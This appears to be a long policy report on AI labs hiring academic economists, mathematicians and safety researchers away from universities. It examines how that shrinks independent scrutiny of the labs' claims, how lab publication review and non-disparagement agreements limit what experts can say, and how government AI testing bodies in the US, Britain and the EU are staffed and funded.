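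An estimate has to start from a particular claim, such as Google's finding that AI is helping workers and not replacing them. A researcher could then make two separate lists of people who study the subject, for example everyone who wrote a working paper on AI and the economy in the past three years, and everyone who spoke about it at an academic conference. Neither list will be complete, but the overlap between them gives a clue to how many people both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ names, and m names appear on both, the estimated size of the whole group is:

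N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

In an invented example, there are 120 authors and 60 speakers, and 40 people are on both lists. Two-thirds of the speakers are also authors, so the list of authors probably contains about two-thirds of the whole group, and the group has about 180 people. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Famous economists both write papers and give talks, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Using two lists from different countries, or from economists with different methods, would reduce the problem.

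Most of the 180 could not test Google's claim. Some study robots or patents, and others take money from a lab. The researcher could pick 60 of them at random, read their recent papers and funding disclosures, and count how many have the right skills and no ties to a lab. If 15 pass, about 45 of the 180 should, though with a sample of that size the true number could easily be from 30 to 60.

Fewer people can check a narrower claim. If a lab forecast how much very advanced AI would speed up economic growth, perhaps only 12 independent economists would know the growth models well enough to find a mistake. The table shows what would happen if three members of each group left, under the same assumption as the earlier model of error-checking, that each person has an independent 10% chance of spotting a given error.

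| Who could check the claim | Number at first | Share lost when three leave | Chance that everyone misses the error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who studies AI and the economy | 180 | 1.7% | Almost zero, before and after |
| Independent economists with the skills to test a claim about jobs | 45 | 6.7% | 0.9%, then 1.2% |
| Independent economists who model growth under very advanced AI | 12 | 25% | 28%, then 39% |

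The three departures are trivial in the top row and serious in the bottom row, which is why people can look at the same list of names and disagree about whether it matters. Someone who thinks of economics as a large profession has the top row in mind, while Kinder's remark about the bench fits the bottom row.

Even the bottom row may understate the damage, because labs don't recruit at random. If the three who left were the best of the twelve and each had a 30% chance of catching the error, all twelve together would have missed it 13% of the time. The remaining nine would miss it 39% of the time, three times as often. On the other hand, the subject is fashionable, and young economists may be taking it up faster than older ones leave. Checking this would require repeating the estimate every year with the same rules and counting newcomers as carefully as departures.

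The calculation also assumes that everyone who could check a claim would do so, but some have no time, and others may hope for a job at the lab. A simple test would be to count how many outsiders published a detailed response to each of the labs' last ten economic reports within three months of its release. If 45 economists are able to respond and only four ever do, persuading a few more to respond might do more good than stopping three from leaving.

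### Temporary leave

Imas, Jones, Korinek and Tsimerman are on leave, as Levinstein was at first. Leave looks like a smaller loss than resignation, and it may turn out to be one, because the professor keeps a job to return to and her university can get back someone who has seen how a lab works. 张 reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes this as the ideal, with academics learning things in industry that they could not learn on campus, then returning to teach them to students.

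A professor on leave to work at a lab is no more independent of it than any other employee. Her university's website may still list her as a professor, and the public may still see her as one. Tiku reports that the Federal Reserve named Jones to a task force on AI in July, after he had joined Anthropic. The company said he was serving as an independent expert. He may well be giving the task force his honest opinion, but a count of its outside experts should not include him while Anthropic employs him.

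Leave can also delay the appointment of a successor, because a university that expects a professor back next year has reason to keep the post open. 爱范儿 reports that students told *The Atlantic* some courses had suddenly disappeared because the professors were on leave at AI companies. A professor who returns with shares in the lab will still have a financial interest in its success.

The loss of expert work outside the labs depends mainly on how many people return. Suppose ten experts each take a year's leave. If they all come back on time, the loss is ten years of work. If only three do and the other seven stay away for five years, it is 38 years. The three-in-ten proportion is based on the five-year return rate in the payroll study. The rate is probably higher for people on formal leave, because the study also includes researchers who had resigned outright.

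Gonzalez thinks most of his colleagues who have gone to AI labs on leave will stay in industry, because it would be very hard to give up a lab's computing resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

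## What experts say about why they move and what they can publish

Gonzalez says his colleagues moved for the labs' computing power, a reason unrelated to whether their subject has a future. Few of the experts who have moved have explained themselves at length in public. Among those who have, only Jacob Tsimerman clearly fits an assumption behind part of the worry about scrutiny, which is that experts join labs because they expect AI to absorb their field, and so train no successors. He gives a second reason too.

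### Expecting AI to take over a field

Tsimerman's forecast that AI will overtake mathematicians within two years matters to him personally. He told Quanta Magazine that he loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it. In May 2026 he wrote on X that many mathematicians get most of their enjoyment from solving problems, and that many of them might not want to carry on if that disappeared.

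His gloom about mathematics seems to have made leaving easier, but he went to OpenAI because of the danger he sees in AI. In Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me*, a science journalist who interviewed him reports that he hasn't yet found the same joy in AI research but feels compelled to switch because the risks are so great. TOE, a podcast that spoke to him ten days after he won the Fields Medal, describes his departure from academia as temporary and says he is grieving over it.

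Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, had the same fear but drew a different conclusion. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he says he was depressed for two months in 2025 after finding that a ChatGPT model could draw on the literature of his own specialities. He wondered whether his career had been reduced to the last 3–5% of a proof, the part that a model couldn't retrieve. He later decided that AI would take over much of the routine work and leave mathematicians more time for the creative part. That change of mind led him to look for a job in the industry. He took leave to join Axiom Math, a start-up that builds tools for checking proofs and is not a frontier lab.

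Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 even though he did not expect AI to match humans across the board within two or three years. He was very unsure about this, and added in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he should completely rethink his decision if AI matching humans that soon began to look possible.

Some experts who expect AI to do much of their field's work stay outside the labs. One is Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work the council did then. He had earlier told a reporter that, given a choice between 20 staff economists and today's AI systems, he would regretfully choose the AI. The reaction was mostly negative, including from friends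 and former colleagues, which suggests that his view is not the consensus among economists.

There is little survey evidence on how many specialists share these expectations, and the best-known survey asked AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported forecasts collected from 2,778 of them in late 2023. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would fully automate every occupation by 2116. AI has since advanced so quickly that the dates are of little use, but the gap between them shows that people can expect AI to do all the tasks in a job without expecting the job to vanish. A survey that asked only about tasks would therefore make belief in absorption look much more common than it is.

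### Computing power, safety and pay

Experts more often mention what a lab would let them do. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor of computer science, joined Google DeepMind because she wanted to make AI safer, and safety research on the most advanced models needs data, computing power and a budget that she could get there. AI agents now add to the labs' advantage in resources. Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's figure that agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by its median researcher.

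Carlini said he joined a lab mainly for influence. He studies the security weaknesses of large models, and at a company that trains them he could change a model's design before its release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and a job at a university or non-profit would have required advising. Finally, he could leave a lab after two months if the job went badly, whereas he would have felt bound to stay at a university or non-profit for two or three years.

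Hardly anyone says they moved for money, but employers in both academia and the labs think many people do. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, named the labs' prospective stock market listings, along with computing power and data, as things that draw her professors away, The News International reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly warned his staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money and not the mission, according to 新智元. He was talking about recruits in general, most of whom are probably engineers.

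The evidence is thinnest for biologists and physicists. Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* quotes Jumper's announcement, which gives no reason for his move. The economists Imas, Jones and Korinek have written a great deal about AI and growth, so an interest in the labs' data is plausible, but any claim about which inducement mattered most to them would be a guess.

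### How far to trust these explanations

People who explain a new job in public know that their new employer and old colleagues are listening, so they have good reason to talk about the company's mission and not mention their stock. Even a friendly, detailed interview can get their pay wrong. *Physics Today* first reported that Ono had said he held no equity in Axiom, but later corrected the article because he does own shares in the company, which investors valued at $1.6 billion in early 2026. He says his salary is similar to his old one, which is probably true, but the shares could be the larger part of his pay.

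What people did before they moved is better evidence of their motives than what they say. Tsimerman worked at two investment firms during graduate school and went back to mathematics because he preferred the freedom, so he had already passed up one well-paid career. He also stopped taking graduate students, which a professor is unlikely to do for show. Both facts support his account, although he chose to leave finance long before an AI company offered him a job.

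Carlini spent months choosing between Anthropic, a university job and a new security non-profit that several funders had shown interest in. He could therefore have become a funded, full-time outside critic, but he decided that he would have more effect inside. More funding for outside work would not have changed his mind unless it had come with some influence over models before their release.

These statements come from a few well-known people who could choose where to work and were willing to explain their decisions. A young biologist with student debt may have quite different reasons and no audience for them. The statements are enough to reject the idea that experts generally move because they have given up on their fields, but they can't show how common each motive is.

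### Getting a paper approved

Experts who work for a lab usually need its permission to publish. Carlini's account of Google DeepMind is the most useful description of this process because he wrote it under his own name. He says that approval for papers became considerably harder to get over his seven years at the company, and that he managed to publish only by persisting regardless of the rules. He also objected to making scientists hedge their papers like legal briefs, which suggests that the review affected wording as well as whether a paper appeared.

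Carlini points out that outsiders wouldn't have noticed anything, because his papers kept coming out. The Becker Friedman Institute highlights the 65% fall in papers after researchers move to industry, but a paper count can't distinguish papers that nobody wrote from papers that a company blocked.

Carlini joined Anthropic partly because its staff assured him that they treat safety research as something to share, but keep secret how they train their best models. He spent more than twenty hours questioning people there, from founders to junior researchers. He admits that he received special treatment and doesn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. A less famous researcher with fewer offers would have less power to insist on them.

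Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku in July 2026 that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry had refused to let them publish. He compared their position to that of a climate researcher at Exxon. Carson would not name the firms, so nobody can check what the papers said or why the companies objected, and some of the firms may not be frontier labs. But he has no obvious reason to make the industry look bad. He chairs a political fund-raising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, and he said he didn't really blame the companies, because they are "not in the business of truth-telling".

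The papers did reach Carson, so a ban on publication doesn't keep every finding from people with political influence. But it prevents other economists from checking the work, so a legislator who reads a private draft can't know whether it would hold up to their criticism.

Several older disputes are better documented:

- In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take its employees' names off it. She objected and lost her job. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards and that she had resigned. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, still appeared in 2021, with authors at the University of Washington.
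- In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked Helen Toner, a member of the company's board, over a research paper she had co-written that compared its approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Fortune (2024) recalls the episode as an earlier case of trouble at OpenAI over what people wished to publish.
- In 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for highly advanced AI, resigned partly because he found the limits on publishing too tight. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped to write OpenAI's own.

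Outsiders made a difference in the first case because Gebru's university co-authors did not need Google's permission. In the last case, Brundage regained his freedom by leaving OpenAI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he wanted to work more freely on issues that affect the whole industry, and he went on to be the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. However, OpenAI disbanded his team and moved the team's economic researchers under its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

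These cases span several years and only two companies, and people who give in quietly leave no record, so the cases can't show how often labs block papers. They do show that the restrictions have affected senior people with strong reputations, who should be the hardest to silence. Molly Kinder, the former Brookings researcher, has such restrictions in mind when she says that the labs' new economists will be a loss to public debate if they can't speak freely. In her view, the damage depends on the terms of the job, and a lab could avoid much of it by letting its economists disagree with it in print.

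### Silence after leaving

Departing OpenAI employees also risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. *Obsolete* dates the practice to at least 2019. It became public in 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

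The agreements weakened scrutiny in a way outsiders could not see at the time. If a specialist left OpenAI in 2021 and never criticised it, an outsider might have concluded she had found nothing to criticise. Once the terms were known, outsiders could infer nothing from her silence. The agreements also undermined the benefit Hirschman expected from people who resign to speak out, since the people with most to say about the company also had shares to lose.

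People who leave labs now seem freer to speak publicly. Mrinank Sharma made his resignation from Anthropic public on 9 February 2026 (Kara, 2026, *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*), and Hitzig and Robinson criticised OpenAI in national publications after they quit. Former staff may still have to keep technical details confidential, which limits how much of their criticism others can verify. Some join outside evaluators. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT while an economist at OpenAI, now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR (METR, *Tom Cunningham*).

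### The labs' reply

The labs answer that they publish unwelcome results and release data that nobody else has. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, said in May that its research gives the public better information, including when the results reflect badly on AI. Google told Tiku that society needs more research so that decision-makers can respond to what is actually happening. Chatterji has argued that OpenAI helps policymakers by publishing quickly, while they still have time to act.

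The claim about data holds up well in Anthropic's case. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo studied wages using Anthropic's published records of how people use Claude. They sorted 321 occupations by how heavily people used Claude for the work involved, then compared wage changes in the high-use and low-use groups since the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the high-use occupations, and by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. They found no effect on the number of jobs.

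Other changes since 2022 may have hit the same occupations, and Claude's users are not typical of all workers. But outsiders reached this unflattering result about AI using Anthropic's own data, which would have been much harder if the company had kept the records private.

Pamela Mishkin had pushed OpenAI to share its usage data, but at a summit in India in February 2026 she had to explain to policymakers that such data has limits. Edlich and Slok got further by combining usage data with wage statistics, which come from outside the labs. Mishkin also said that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker is automated and give too little attention to nearer effects, such as worse jobs or employers using AI to justify restructuring. An economist at a lab could publish everything she writes and still miss these effects if her team never studies them.

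In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists describe how they choose their topics. These include layoffs, changes in work and the distribution of economic power, so they aren't limited to good news. The economists say that a small team inside a lab can't be the sole source of truth. They don't address the disputed question of what happens when a result is unwelcome.

It is harder to confirm that the labs publish findings that hurt them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, describes a public disagreement within one lab. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Peter McCrory, who leads the company's economic research, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. McCrory has some real freedom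 if he can contradict his chief executive publicly, but his finding is reassuring, and a company facing public anger over jobs has little reason to suppress it. The two men were also talking about different periods, so both could be right.

Other recent reports from the labs have a similar tone. In its July report, Google said that AI was helping workers. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations by how AI might affect them and concludes that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern", though it does identify jobs at risk of automation. OpenAI published it under Global Affairs, the heading it uses for its dealings with governments. This suggests that governments were the intended readers, but it doesn't prove bias.

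In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The study shows that outsiders can sometimes get the evidence they need without a lab's help. Its contrast with the labs' reports doesn't prove that the labs hide bad news, because the economists used different data and asked different questions.

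A few published examples could never settle whether the labs are selective. Suppose that a share *f* of a lab's studies are reassuring and the lab publishes all of these, but publishes each worrying study with probability *q*. The share of reassuring studies that the public sees is then:

f / (f + (1 − f)q)

If half of a lab's studies are reassuring and it publishes all of those but only half of the worrying ones, two-thirds of its published studies will be reassuring. If it publishes only one in five of the worrying studies, the share rises to 83%. In both cases the lab could truthfully say it had published unfavourable findings. To detect the bias, an outsider would need to know how many studies the lab had started.

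OpenAI now selects some outside economists for projects that use its data and tools, through its Economic Research Exchange. The projects have agreed milestones, rules on data and "review processes". The company says it wants independent evidence, but how independent the findings are will depend on what the reviewers can change. Removing only private information would leave the findings intact, but if OpenAI could object to conclusions, visiting economists would be in much the same position as its staff. Zingales's warning about companies that share data only with congenial researchers also applies, because OpenAI picks the projects.

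### Experts who stay outside

Stephen Casper, the Harvard researcher whose former colleagues at MIT imagined a future at Anthropic, thinks the labs influence people they haven't hired. He told Tiku that just knowing the companies are recruiting can narrow what researchers study and what policies they recommend. Economists found similar leniency among patent examiners, who have to decide every application. It would be much harder to measure among researchers, because they can avoid an awkward subject without anyone noticing.

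In May 2026 Casper announced that he would never work for a big technology company. His Harvard Kennedy School profile repeats the vow and adds that he has never signed a non-disparagement agreement. Breaking such a public vow would harm his reputation, so readers have less reason to suspect him of angling for a job. He is not neutral, however. His AI Frontiers author page lists a 2025 article in which he compared corporate capture of AI research to the days of Big Tobacco. He is also not wholly independent of the industry's money, since he would accept funding that originated with a lab if it came through a third party, a position he explained by pointing to recent uncertainty over federal science funding.

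Experts who stay outside the labs may have less access than insiders and also less chance of being heard by lawmakers. Casper said he made his vow after a friend who works on Capitol Hill claimed that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some tie to industry. This claim is second-hand, but it would make sense if lawmakers assume only insiders know what the newest models can do.

Others who stayed outside the labs still work on questions that interest them. Bharat Chandar, who explained with Frazier why they had turned away from lab jobs, is one of the three economists behind the payroll study of young workers. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who has experimented widely with new tools, told Ultracold that technology companies are trying to reshape the public's idea of what mathematics is and what mathematicians are for. Tsimerman, who like Tao takes AI's effect on mathematics very seriously,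 has joined a lab.

Before ChatGPT, labs including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group often let established academics work for them while keeping a part-time university post, according to Fortune (2025). Professors disagree about whether these arrangements have become rarer. Experts with both jobs could keep teaching, but they still had to consider their employer before criticising a lab.

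Earlier interviews give some support to Casper's impression that the labs influence academics from a distance. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture US regulation. The table shows how many experts mentioned each of the most common channels of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
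|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts measure the experts' concerns rather than the power of each channel, and seventeen people are too few to represent the whole field. Still, more of them mentioned influence over academics than the cultural capture that Kwak had seen in banking. They mainly feared that the industry would end up with weak regulation or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The interviews were about two years before this year's hiring of economists and philosophers, so the experts were describing influence that the labs already had over academics who worked elsewhere.

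## Staffing of government testing bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Experts who want to study the newest models without working for a lab can look for a job in government. Labs let the American and British testing bodies examine models before release. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American body, labs often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. The European Union's AI Office is also a regulator and can fine labs that break the EU's AI Act. All three bodies need people whom the labs also want, so any drain of outside expertise into the labs should show in their staffing.

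None of the three bodies appears to publish what share of its staff came from labs or where staff go when they leave. The other measures in the table come from different sources and dates. Dollar figures for Britain use a rate of $1.35 to the pound.

| | United States: CAISSI | Britain: AI Security Institute | European Union: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No public count; probably 80 or fewer (2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 140 (2026) |
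| Technical staff | No public count | Over 100 (June 2026) | Most of the 40-plus people in its safety unit (2026) |
| Budget | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | £66 million a year, or $89 million (June 2026) | €46.5 million (2025) |
| Specialists' pay | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale (2025) | Mostly £65,000–£145,000, or $88,000–$196,000 (2025–26) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
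| Known recruits from AI companies | Paul Christiano (OpenAI) | Jade Leung (OpenAI), Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind) | Simon Möller (Google) |
| Known departures | An unknown number in the 2025 cuts; two directors (2026) | Irving, to start a non-profit (2026); Jasmine Wang, to OpenAI (by 2026) | At least two people, to the British institute (2025) |
| Legal power over labs | None | None | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
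| Publication of findings | Reported pause in June 2026, since partly lifted | Publishes research and some test results | Enforcement began only in August 2026 |

### Money and headcount

The American centre is the smallest of the three, though outsiders have to estimate its size. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute had about 250 people in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Together, these figures suggest that the American centre has about 80 people at most. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026, and the centre does only part of that work.

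Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for AI at NIST, according to members of the House in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the total at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the budget will shrink unless Congress replaces the money. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Congress was still considering the plan in June.

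The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. It divided the work into four parts and costed the staff for each:

- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run tests and follow progress in AI
- $10.2 million to share findings, shape international standards and work with industry

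These come to $52 million. The rest pays for managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing power. The estimate assumes that each employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and costs the government about $350,000 once benefits and other expenses are included. It then adds 10% for overheads, and on top of that 10% for contractors and 8% for computing. If P is the total cost of staff, then:

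budget = P × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ 1.3P

By this calculation, $84 million would support about 185 people, and the current $15 million about 33. The centre may well employ more than 33, since many of its staff must earn less than the top rate.

The gap between $15 million and $84 million overstates how much scrutiny of American labs is missing. Some of the extra money would pay for promoting American standards abroad and studying Chinese AI. The Institute for Progress also favours a larger centre, and it costed every task in the administration's plan without asking whether each was worth doing. It estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million, close to what the administration requested, and would still run basic tests for the most serious risks. But $84 million isn't extravagant, because Britain spends about as much on its institute.

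### Cuts, dismissals and a pause on publication in Washington

The Commerce Department created the American centre in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with labs, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

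The first known staff losses came from government cuts. In February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs within days, and that this would gut the AI Safety Institute. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably still on probation. By May 2025 NIST as a whole had lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. CyberScoop later put the total at more than 700 positions since President Trump took office. Neither count shows how many people tested AI models or where they went next. Some may have joined labs, but only after the government had pushed them out.

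In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. He was reportedly forced out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the White House intervened, partly out of hostility to the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the government had declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain.

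In the Commerce Department's milder account, an official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Both versions of the timing could be true, because a new official can spend his first four days on formalities. The accounts differ on the motive, and the department gave none. It seems unlikely that the department objected to people from labs in general, since Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. The White House's quarrel with one company is a better explanation.

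Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

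No permanent appointment appears to have followed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, suggests that control of the centre was moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made this necessary. Raman is the last publicly named head, but he may have less say over the centre's work than Kratsios and Cairncross.

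In June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says the pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, and that testing would continue internally. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but that would justify withholding only the dangerous details, not whole reports.

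The order, signed on 2 June, directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It allowed the director of the National Security Agency to decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) argued that other researchers build on its findings and that American companies use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

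The pause was partial and temporary. NIST has since published the centre's assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, joint work with the British institute, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's performance. It is less clear whether the centre has resumed regular reports on new American models. An assessment of a Chinese model does little to help an outsider check a system card from OpenAI or Anthropic.

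Even unpublished findings have had limited influence within the government. Straight Arrow News reports that Commerce officials told Anthropic in June to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Hiring more biologists at the centre would not have changed this, because no official had to consider their findings.

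### Britain's institute

The British institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, then became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. Ministers gave it more money and more freedom to hire than its American counterpart had. In June 2026, UK AISI's *About* listed over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. The institute had about 90 technical staff the previous August, so if people were leaving for labs, it was replacing them at least as fast as they left.

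UK AISI pays more than the usual civil service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. Its *Expression of Interest* lists a base salary of £39,850 for the lowest technical grade, which the allowance raises to between £65,000 and £75,000. On the highest grade, the allowance raises the salary from £74,605 to £145,000. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base salary alone to a pension, which is about £21,600 on the highest grade.

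Many of the institute's scientific leaders have worked at labs. BusinessCloud reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The institute's directors, however, have come from government. The first, Oliver Ilott, left for a more senior civil service post in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser, became director.

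The institute's best-documented departure is Geoffrey Irving's. He left Google DeepMind to join it in December 2023 and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls it his favourite job to date and says he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a non-profit there to research alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and to continue advising the institute. By November UK AISI's *Careers* described him as its former chief scientist.

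Irving could presumably have returned to a lab, but he chose a non-profit, so the government loses his expertise while it remains outside the labs. He urged experienced researchers to apply for his old job, and wrote that working within government had become easier over time because officials gave the institute more freedom once it had produced results. He was unlikely to dwell on the job's frustrations in an essay meant partly to recruit, but he had no obvious need to praise an employer he was leaving.

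In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute's staff for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), complained on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer and had then proposed a date when members would be away. De Zoete had only just become director, which may explain the delay. Still, legislators need advice from people who don't work for labs, and here the government's own experts were slow to provide it.

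### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act. It can evaluate models, demand information, order companies to correct faults and impose fines. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission can also interview an AI company's staff during an investigation. An American or British tester who loses a lab's goodwill may lose access to its models, but the Commission can require access.

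The EU's AI Office has had trouble recruiting. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. According to the publication Transformer, one reason was pay of $55,000 to $120,000, which was lightly taxed but far below what labs offered. Hiring also took months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and officials felt pressure to balance nationalities. At least two staff members left for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025.

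By 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had grown to more than 140 people. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 of them worked in the office's safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the others promote AI research and industry. The two units that enforce the AI Act's rules had 71 people in total in August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports.

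The latest recruitment round is for about 40 more people in those two units during 2027. Even if the office fills every post and loses nobody, the units will have about 111 staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts, which the office can extend to six years at most. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a general test for Commission staff. The Commission wants specialists in biological and chemical weapons, computer security and the economics of AI, but it is also recruiting lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of new testers will be well below 40. It may still cancel or delay the posts if the EU's budget doesn't cover them. Applying would be a considerable risk for a biologist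 with a permanent university job.

### Recruits from the labs

The British and American institutes both treated experience at frontier AI companies as a key measure of success in recruitment, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Less than three months after its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined total of more than 50 years of such experience.

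Government testing bodies had good reason to want staff who had built AI systems. The Institute for Progress points out that a model's performance depends increasingly on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find out what the model can do. They must also read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. People who have built such systems know what to look for. Without them, a government might have to rely on the labs to explain its own test results.

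The worry is that former lab staff will bring the labs' outlook with them, as Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts. Irving provides some first-hand evidence. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do was better suited to a lab. He later called this a "bad take" and attributed it partly to "AI lab blinders". He argues that safety teams at AI companies choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of the access they have and partly because of shared preferences and "a dose of groupthink".

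A tester with the assumptions Irving describes might be strict about the dangers that labs already study and overlook others, though Irving doesn't suggest that he was ever lenient towards DeepMind. He says two years in government changed his mind, which suggests that such assumptions can fade. A testing body might therefore gain from employing a mix of people who recently left labs, people who left years ago and people who never worked at one.

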